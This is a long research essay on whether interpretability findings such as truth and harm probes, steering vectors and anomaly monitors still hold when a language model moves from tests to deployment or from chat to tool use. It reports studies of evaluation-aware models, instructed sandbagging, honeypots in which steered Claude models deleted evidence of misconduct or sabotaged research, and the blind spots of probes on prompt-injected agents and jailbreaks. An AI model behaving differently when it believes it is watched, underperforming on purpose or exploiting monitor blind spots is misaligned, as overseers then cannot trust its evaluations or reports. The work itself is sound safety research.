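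In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua and colleagues trained models to act one way in evaluation and another in deployment, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. They then steered the models on prompts that would normally trigger the evaluation behaviour, and the models acted as they had been trained to act in deployment. Steering in the opposite direction also worked. Because the researchers knew the deployment behaviour in advance, they could distinguish the effect of steering from general damage to the model, which would be unlikely to produce exactly that behaviour.

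The method worked on models that Hua's team had trained to distinguish tests from deployment, but it may not work on an ordinary model. A model that learns the difference without this training may rely on other cues and represent them along other directions.

Nguyen and colleagues' steering experiment also shows the value of a known answer. They told Llama to underperform on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They measured how much of the hidden ability an intervention brought back:

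recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

| Intervention | Recovery | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with probe directions | under 5% | under 18% |
| SAE feature for Japanese emoticons | 21.8% | 25% |
| Most effective SAE feature | 25% | 26% |
| Sentence in the prompt about being deployed | 83% | 51% |

The two SAE features raised the model's score from 16% to 26%, but the questions have four options, so random guessing would give 25%. The features may have revealed no knowledge and only stopped the model from deliberately avoiding the right answers. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the features may have just added noise. Without the true score of 58.6% for comparison, the rise could easily have been mistaken for the discovery of a hidden ability.

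The weak effect of the probe directions is less surprising, because Llama was following an instruction to underperform and could do so without using a representation of being tested.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) rebuilt Hua's direction in six ordinary models, using the same 16 pairs of prompts, which contrast phrases like "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, the direction at the best layer distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. The benchmark prompts and user conversations also differ in topic, style and length, but the two prompts in each pair do not, so a purely stylistic explanation is less likely.

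The same scores barely predicted whether a model would mention a test. The highest rank correlation in any model was 0.188, compared with 0.134 for random directions in that model. Yet steering towards "evaluation" made three of the four steered models mention tests more often. The direction can therefore influence how often a model mentions tests without explaining why it mentions one on a particular prompt.

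### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

Anthropic has run such experiments on its own models before release. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), it chose 14 vectors that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasts an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an AI simply having a conversation. The researchers steered against one vector at a time, at every token.

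| Test | Runs that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective vector | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

In one honeypot, the model learned that a compliance scan might uncover its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence unnoticed. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. It deleted the files when the testing-versus-conversation vector was suppressed, which suggests that unverbalised awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. However, the steered model did not reason about whether it should delete them, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its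 reasoning.

As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE features on the honeypot prompts. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so the effect doesn't follow from just any strong disturbance. Learned features are a stricter control than random vectors, as in the blackmail experiments on agents. But Anthropic scaled the random features only to the length of the ten deliberately chosen features. It did not equalise the lengths of the four vectors from prompt pairs, so their effect could still be due to a larger change to the model's activations.

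The control also can't rule out that a vector contains more than test awareness. Someone who stops suspecting a message is fake may become easier to manipulate, whether or not they were thinking about tests. In longer automated audits, suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, and did not lead it to pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic adds that test awareness might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, without any strategy to deceive.

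Unsteered runs gave only weak support. In 1,000 honeypot runs of an earlier version of the model, the chosen features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance when the model had not mentioned a test. They explained little of the variation between runs.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.5. According to Hua, suppressing the vectors again reduced mentions of tests but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had stopped training on honeypot-like prompts by then, and Hua suspects the newer model relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well. The intervention may also have been too weak, because it changed only one layer.

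Nayan and colleagues found that the number of layers steered can matter. Steering one layer had almost no effect on how well the models they tried could recognise tests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering three layers together changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while matched random vectors did not. Steering towards "evaluation" made Llama more likely to comply, which is the opposite of Anthropic's result. One possible reason is that Llama treats a test as hypothetical, so that a harmful answer seems to do no harm, while Claude treats it as a trap. Developers therefore can't assume that test awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

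Awareness of being tested has increased in Anthropic's 2026 models, but there is less published evidence about its effects. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports that the model mentions tests significantly more than earlier models did. It also reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real usage, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Heidari and colleagues cite another 2026 case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often.

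In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored whether an internal sense of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, the level at which the judge links awareness to a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. The post objects that the system card gives almost no information about how large the effect on behaviour is, or even its direction. The objection is fair, because a judge's inference from a transcript is weaker evidence than an intervention, and awareness could make the model's choice better or worse.

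### When the steering vector also comes from a test

All of these steering experiments took place in tests. A steered test is still a test, with one direction changed. To treat the result as a forecast of real use, a developer has to assume that

h(real use) ≈ h(test) − αv

at least in the respects that affect behaviour. But v usually comes from short artificial prompts, and the prompt that claims to describe a real situation is as artificial as the one that announces a test. That suppressing v reproduces deployed behaviour is therefore itself a transfer claim, and one about the vector's causal role.

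Noël's cosines suggest that ablating v could leave much of a model's representation of being tested intact. If that representation had a cosine of 0.37 with v on a given prompt, ablating v would leave √(1 − 0.37²), or 93%, of its length.

One remedy is to average the directions over many wordings. Noël found that 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all 36 combinations, and averaging should cancel much of the rest. But the averaged direction would still represent announcements of tests, and a realistic test contains no announcement.

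A reader of Hua's post proposed building the pairs from real user queries instead, and rewriting each one as an artificial test of nearly the same situation. A vector from such pairs would contain little besides the difference between real use and a test. Hua thought the idea reasonable but guessed that the open-weight models of the time could not tell such similar prompts apart.

Hua also recommends steering until the model never mentions a test, on several layers if necessary, because this would give more confidence that unverbalised awareness is gone too. Another reader objected that the steering vector might only make the model less likely to mention the test. Heidari and colleagues' results support this objection, at least for open models, because what their probe detected correlated only weakly with what the models wrote.

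The most direct reply is to compare tests with real usage. Heidari's use of real conversations and Anthropic's statement about Sonnet 5 are steps towards this, but both concern whether the difference between the two can be decoded. To test its causal role, a developer could add the test vector to copies of real conversations and check whether the model's behaviour moves towards what it does in tests. The developer could also compare misconduct in steered tests with misconduct in actual use, but that would take a great deal of data. If one conversation in 100,000 offers a serious opportunity for misconduct and the model takes it 5% of the time, misconduct will occur on average once in two million conversations.

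The Sonnet 4.5 system card therefore calls for more realistic tests, and says that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived ones would not be enough. Probes could help build such tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest having a language model revise test prompts until a probe no longer flags them. Revising against a fixed probe might only produce prompts that the probe misses but the model still recognises as tests, so developers would need to train a new probe after each revision to distinguish the revised tests from real conversations. If even the new probe could not separate them, there would be less reason to think that the model could, and less need to steer the model.

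## How to detect that a finding no longer holds

Researchers found nearly every failure described so far by using labelled examples from the new regime. A developer who runs a probe on live traffic usually has none at first. They can still use unlabelled activations to detect unusual inputs, and questions with known answers to detect a faulty readout. But they need labelled data from both regimes to tell whether decodability, the readout or the causal role has failed.

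### Distance from familiar activations

The cheapest alarm compares each new activation with a reference collection from the regime in which researchers made the finding. Ordinary distance is a poor measure here, because activations vary much more along some directions than along others. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here μ is the average reference activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. If the coordinates vary independently, the formula divides each one's deviation from the average by its standard deviation, then computes the ordinary Euclidean distance.

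Suppose there are two independent coordinates with mean 0 and variances 4 and 0.25. For the points (2, 2) and (4, 0), the distances are

d(2, 2) = √(4/4 + 4/0.25) = √17 ≈ 4.1

d(4, 0) = √(16/4 + 0/0.25) = 2.0

The point (4, 0) is farther from the average than (2, 2) in ordinary distance, at 4.0 compared with 2.8, but it is much less unusual. If the reference activations are normally distributed, about 14% of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (4, 0), and 0.02% have a larger one than (2, 2).

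Directions with little ordinary variation therefore count most. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), which tracks how activations change from layer to layer, reports that the most informative anomalies appear in these directions.

A full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has more than eight million distinct entries, so many detectors estimate only the variances. Another option is to shorten the vector first. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applied the Mahalanobis distance to the outputs of probes at every layer and needed no examples of anomalies.

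### Reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder provides another alarm, since it learns to rebuild activations like those in its training data and may do worse on others. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the rebuilding error with a penalty for rare features:

energy = ‖h − D(z)‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here, s is the median error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples where feature i is active. A feature active in 1% of examples adds 4.6 per unit of strength, while one active in half of them adds nothing.

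They first tested the idea on a small model trained only on children's stories without typos. Putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features in one of the later layers. With typos in half the words, the average energy rose from 527.9 to 568.7. In a set with typos in 20% of the words, energy was almost uncorrelated with Mahalanobis distance (|r| below 0.09), so a normal value on one measure is little evidence that the other is normal too.

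Suresh and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B. They selected the 100 features that correlated most with success. On average, 10.2 of these features were active in a successful jailbreak and 5.3 in an unsuccessful one. Some of that gap must come from how they selected the features. However, successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall, and that difference does not depend on the selection.

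### Changed meaning and harmless novelty

Both alarms measure how common an activation is, p(h), but a finding about truth or harm concerns what the activation indicates, p(y | h). *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls a change in the inputs *covariate shift* and a change in what they mean *semantic shift*.

Suppose that true answers score 2 along a truth direction and false answers score −2, with equal numbers of each. If the direction reverses, true answers score −2 and false answers score 2, but the collection of activations as a whole stays the same. No alarm can detect this without labels for which answers are true. A real conversation would also change other parts of the activations, so an alarm might still go off, but it might also go off in an equally long conversation in which the direction didn't reverse.

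Familiar elements can also combine into something unfamiliar. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car behind a truck carrying traffic lights. Nothing in the image is unusual by itself, so a detector that measures visual distance may treat the scene as normal.

A detector can also raise a false alarm over a harmless difference, such as length. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested several anomaly scores based on how a small language model's activations change across layers. One score separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length.

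Even with length controlled, some anomalous groups scored as *more* normal than the reference group. On a set of hateful and ordinary tweets, a classifier trained on nine features had an AUROC of 0.644, but a distance computed from the same features had only 0.444. The average squared distance of a group explains how this can happen:

average d² = (squared distance of the group's centre from μ) + (spread of the group around its own centre)

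Suppose the reference group has two independent coordinates with variance 1, so the average squared distance from its centre is 2. A new group whose centre is at distance 1 from the reference centre, with a variance of 0.25 in each coordinate, has an average squared distance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 from that same point. Although the new group's centre has shifted, most of its members are closer to the reference centre than the reference group's own average. In Saghir's data, the hateful tweets also had a more distant centre and a smaller spread. The reversal was not universal. Of ten earlier datasets that Saghir re-examined, five gave scores above chance and five were inconclusive.

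Typos rarely change what a question means, but they can make a model less accurate. In Suresh and colleagues' tests, typos in 5% of the words cut Llama's accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark from 66.7% to 51.0%. A novelty alarm can therefore usefully warn that performance may drop, but it doesn't show whether a particular direction still works.

Novelty alarms can also complement a classifier. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models (classifiers that label conversations as safe or unsafe) on data that excluded seven kinds of misconduct. For example, function calls always succeed in the training data, but in one test set a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. A guard model may have learned that conversations with function calls are safe, but a novelty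 alarm can still flag the unfamiliar error.

Feng and colleagues found that adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) raised the share of misconduct caught from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. But they set the false-alarm rate on safe conversations of a familiar kind, so the 45% does not account for false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless ones. They measure those separately, on safe conversations translated into Swahili.

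### A distance alarm on a tool-using agent

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a distance alarm on agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. They recorded the activation just before each action and measured its distance from the average over successful runs, using only variances, not covariances. A run's score is its largest distance at any step. Building the alarm requires no examples of failure, but it does require knowing which runs succeeded.

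| Signal | AUROC for failed runs |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text's embedding | 0.551 |
| Language model asked whether the run failed | 0.433 |

The activations clearly did better than the length or content of the transcript. Their advantage over counting steps is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of the score that transcript length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.679. The AUROC was 0.624 on failures without any tool error.

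How the activation signal compares with the text signal also depends on which model plays the customer. The text signal's AUROC was 0.805 with GPT-4o as the customer but dropped to 0.547 with an open model, while the activation signal's changed only from 0.781 to 0.810.

Of the 660 runs, 596 failed, a far higher rate than a useful product would have. If the scores followed normal distributions like those in the first section's example, a score with an AUROC of 0.787 would catch about 44% of failures while flagging 10% of successful runs. At a 5% failure rate, fewer than one in five flagged runs would then be actual failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the score to decide which runs people review first. The experiment also measured failed tasks rather than failed interpretability findings, so it shows only that distance carries some information about agents.

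### Control questions in the running context

A developer can check directly whether a probe's scores have changed meaning by using a *control question*, which is a question with a known answer. The developer adds the question to a copy of the running conversation, compares the probe's scores with the expected ones, and then discards the copy so that the question cannot influence what the model does next.

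To test a truth probe, a developer can add the question answered "Yes" and again answered "No", as Lampinen and colleagues did, and check that the correct answer scores higher. The same idea works for a harm probe in an agent. The developer could add a request to send a phishing email with the agent's email tool and compare its score with that of a request to send a birthday invitation.

The questions have to be about the conversation's topic, because Lampinen's probe still classified generic facts correctly after its scores for that topic had reversed. Mixing generic and topical questions can hide the reversal. If the probe gets 95% of 90 generic questions right and none of 10 topical ones, its overall accuracy is still about 86%.

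A small set of questions on the topic is enough to detect that a probe has failed completely. Suppose a working probe gets each question right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and the developer raises an alarm if it gets 15 or fewer of 20 right. A working probe would trigger the alarm in about 0.3% of checks, and a probe reduced to guessing would trigger it in more than 99%. Questions on one topic are not independent, so the real error rates would be higher.

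Topical questions are harder to write than generic ones because nobody knows in advance where a conversation will go. A second language model could read the conversation and draft them. The developer would then test each question in an empty context and keep only those the probe gets right, since a probe that never worked on a topic can't be used to detect a change. Topics with no agreed answers, such as whether the model is conscious, can't provide control questions.

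A control question that sounds like an audit might hide the failure it is meant to detect. In the chakras conversation, a message about an evaluation and a self-critical reply largely undid the reversal.

Scores on control questions show whether the same readout still works in the current context. Similarly, adding the steering direction in a copy of the conversation shows whether it still moves the answer as expected. In the chakras conversation, this check would have shown that the direction pushed Gemma towards "no" instead of "yes".

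### Comparing two regimes with labelled data

A developer with labelled examples from both regimes can test each kind of transfer separately. The examples should present the same requests in both regimes, and all versions of a request should be kept together, in either the training set or the test set.

| Step | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Fit a new readout in the new regime | Whether the property is still decodable |
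| Apply the original readout to the new regime | Whether the same readout still ranks examples correctly |
| Keep the original threshold and measure false alarms and detections | Whether the same readout works as a monitor |
| Compute the cosine between the two fitted directions | No kind of transfer directly, but it helps to explain a failed readout |
| Ablate each regime's components in both regimes | Whether the components have the same causal role |

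The first two steps fit in one table of accuracies. For Llama-3.1-8B, Rodríguez and colleagues found these AUROCs for telling harmful requests from benign ones:

| | Tested on chat | Tested on tool prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from chat | 0.947 | 0.809 |
| Direction from tool prompts | 0.923 | 0.892 |

The chat direction (top row) scores 0.138 lower on tool prompts than on chat prompts. Of that drop, 0.055 reflects tool prompts being harder to classify, since even the direction fitted on them reaches only 0.892. The other 0.083 comes from using a direction fitted on chat prompts rather than tool prompts. Separating these two effects requires the bottom row, which shows how the direction fitted on tool prompts performs.

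In the third step, the developer chooses a threshold that flags, say, 5% of harmless examples in the original regime and applies it to the new one. If the false-alarm rate has changed, the developer resets the threshold to flag 5% of harmless examples in the new regime. If this restores detection, the scores had only shifted. Otherwise, the readout no longer ranks enough harmful examples above nearly all the harmless ones.

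A high AUROC cannot replace this step, because a probe can have one and still fail at the threshold used to raise alarms. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B just after it had read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions. The probe predicted whether the agent would follow them, with an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them at least once. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the 38 positive cases fell short of the 40 Gao had required for a firm conclusion.

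A detector can have a high AUROC and still detect no harmful cases at a strict false-alarm limit if a few harmless cases score highest. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful one and the rest score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless cases misses every harmful one. In Gao's test, the agent also attempted each case ten times, and a case counted toward the 5% limit if even one safe attempt raised an alarm, so each case had more chances to produce a false alarm.

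The threshold also needs enough harmless examples. Suppose the developer sets it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. The true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all m cases happen to fall outside the top 5% of the population, which has probability

0.95^m

This first drops below 5% at m = 59. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same calculation gives 299 cases. Repeated attempts at one task do not count as independent cases. On a second agent benchmark, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to support even a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold.

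Directions fitted to small samples from the *same* regime may also differ, so the cosine between directions from different regimes needs a baseline. Rodríguez and colleagues got one by fitting directions to separate halves of the data within each regime. For Llama-3.1-8B, these had a cosine of 0.99, compared with 0.22 between chat and tools, so noise cannot explain the difference. If the within-regime cosine had been only 0.3, 0.22 would have been weak evidence of any change.

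The last step is the cross-ablation test from the section on tools, with random components of similar importance as a control. The test should measure both the behaviour and a probe's score. Suppose ablating the chat components cut refusal by 40 percentage points in chat and 5 with tools, while ablating the tool components cut it by 5 points in chat and 40 with tools. The chat components' causal role in refusal would then not have transferred to tool use.

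It helps to use requests that the model refuses both in chat and when it has tools, since refusal cannot fall much where it is already rare. Rodríguez and colleagues did this when they ablated refusal directions at increasing strengths. Refusal broke down at lower strengths with tools than in chat, but they consider this only suggestive, because a direction may fit one setting better than the other.

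### The Assistant Axis as a measured state

The protocol assumes that the developer knows which regime each example belongs to. In mice, pupil size was a better indicator of brain state than whether the animal was running, and developers may likewise need to measure a language model's state instead of relying on a label such as "long conversation". *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides one candidate measure, a direction that shows how far a model has moved from its usual role as an assistant.

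They began with 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. A language model wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. This gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged how fully each response adopted the role, and Lu and colleagues averaged the activations of those that did, usually at the middle layer. The axis is

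v = average for the default assistant − average over the role vectors

Axes built this way for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B were each similar to the main direction along which that model's role vectors differed, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more likely to claim a human name or life story, and steering towards it reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks that assign a persona.

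Lu and colleagues tested which conversations move a model along the axis by having other language models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The latest user message predicted much of the model's position on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change since its previous reply (R² of 0.10). Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model in its usual role. Emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its inner experience and requests for a distinctive literary voice moved it away from that role. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information until ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant range.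 It refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

Distance from the assistant end correlated moderately with harmful replies on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52), but it does not determine what the model will do. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from that end, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues also tried to limit the movement with *activation capping*:

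h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The vector v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the score of activation h along the axis, and τ is the lowest score allowed. If τ is 2, an activation with a score of 3 is unchanged, while one with a score of 0.5 has 1.5v added to it, which raises its score to 2. This was applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability benchmarks. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and τ by comparing many settings on such tests, so the effect may be somewhat smaller on new prompts. When they replayed conversations in which the models had encouraged delusions or social isolation, the capped models suggested contact with other people instead.

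Developers could use the axis to judge when to distrust another interpretability finding. For example, they could record the axis score alongside a lie detector's scores and check whether the detector becomes less accurate as the model moves away from the assistant end. Conversations about AI consciousness produced both this movement and a reversed truth direction, but in different experiments. Lu and colleagues measured behaviour, so whether the two occur together remains to be tested. The axis itself needs the same checks for transfer as any other direction, because researchers found it in short exchanges with simulated users and open models.

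### How much data each regime needs

When a readout fails, the usual remedy is to train it on examples from the new setting. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many examples this might take for three kinds of probe, which detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations, and Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 datasets, each with a different kind of conversation.

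On Gemma 3 27B, the probes for high stakes and harm came close to their best performance with 80 examples, but the instruction probe needed several hundred. For all three concepts, a median of 7 to 11 generated examples of one kind of conversation, or 9 to 17 real ones, gave half of the improvement that adding examples of that kind could provide. The instruction probe's need for more examples was therefore not due to each kind of conversation being harder to learn.

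What differed was how well examples of one kind prepared the probe for the others. After training on one kind of generated conversation, a high-stakes probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, a harm probe 0.86 and an instruction probe 0.80. On real conversations these figures were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. Checkervarty proposes a rule of thumb for how many times more examples a mixed training set needs than a set of just the right kind:

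R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Here K is the number of kinds and T is the AUROC on kinds absent from training. If T is 1, the kinds are interchangeable and R is 1. If T is 0.5, training on some kinds doesn't help the probe on the others, and R equals K. For the real instruction data, the rule gives 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The rule was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of the 14 real datasets, but on only 8 of 13 generated ones.

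If the same rule held for regimes, a developer could use a small pilot to estimate how many examples are needed to cover them. For example, if there were four regimes and each needed ten examples to reach half of the possible improvement, a mixed set would need about 13 examples if T were 0.95, and about 34 if T were 0.6. Checkervarty studied kinds of conversation that were at most 1,024 tokens long, so the rule may not apply to long agent sessions.

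Adding more examples doesn't always help. Real examples of the right kind brought every probe to an AUROC of at least 0.99, but generated ones levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. With 590 generated examples, the high-stakes probe had an AUROC of only 0.82 on records of tool calls, compared with at least 0.96 on the other three datasets. Going from 80 to 590 examples raised the tool-call AUROC by only 0.02. Generated text also carries the off-policy risks described for lie detectors, so at least some of the examples should come from real sessions of the monitored model.

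### One robust readout or one for each regime

A developer can train a single readout on all regimes or fit a separate one for each, as state-conditioned regression does for mouse neurons. Whether a single readout is good enough depends on how much the directions differ between regimes.

Suppose harmful and harmless requests lie four standard deviations apart along the best direction in each of two regimes, and the remaining variation is the same in every direction. If the two best directions have cosine similarity c, the direction halfway between them is the best compromise and keeps a fraction √((1 + c)/2) of the separation in both regimes. The table shows the share of harmful requests caught in the new regime when the threshold is reset to flag 1% of harmless ones.

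| Cosine between regimes | Old readout | One shared readout | Separate readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 70% | 92% | 95% |
| 0.22 | 7% | 79% | 95% |
| −0.5 | about 0% | 37% | 95% |
| −1 | 0% | 1% | 95% |

Real activations vary unevenly, so a shared readout can do much better than this. One can exist even when a readout trained in one regime reverses in the other, as Jayabahu's probe fitted to both honest and deceptive trials showed. Finding out whether one exists requires training a readout on both regimes together and comparing it with the readouts trained on each separately.

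With separate readouts, each regime needs its own labelled data and its own harmless cases for setting a threshold. Ten regimes need a total of 590 independent harmless cases to support a 5% limit on false alarms, or 2,990 to support a 1% limit. A shared readout needs less training data only if the regimes resemble each other. If training on one regime doesn't help the probe with the others, then by Checkervarty's rule the mixed set has to be as large as the separate sets combined.

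These readouts also need maintenance. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's activity log instead of its activations, and reports that the monitor had to be recalibrated for each deployment. Recalibration takes little computation because the monitor leaves most of its network untrained and fits only the final readout, in a single calculation.

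Separate readouts also require a way to recognise the regime. With a cosine of 0.22 in the table above, they would outperform the shared readout until the system chose the wrong separate readout for nearly one in five harmful requests. Keeping errors below that rate may be easy when the regimes are "tools" and "no tools", because the software can determine with certainty which one applies. It is harder for gradual changes such as persona drift, and an attacker could write prompts that trigger the wrong readout.

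As an intermediate option, a developer could use the same direction in every regime but set a separate threshold for each, which needs only harmless examples from new regimes. The Llama results suggest that this could work for detecting harmful requests with and without tools. The direction from tool prompts had an AUROC of 0.923 on chat, 0.024 below chat's own direction. Across all eight models, using both directions together changed the AUROC on tool prompts by at most 0.02. However, AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so a developer would still have to measure how many harmful requests the shared direction catches at an acceptable false-alarm rate.
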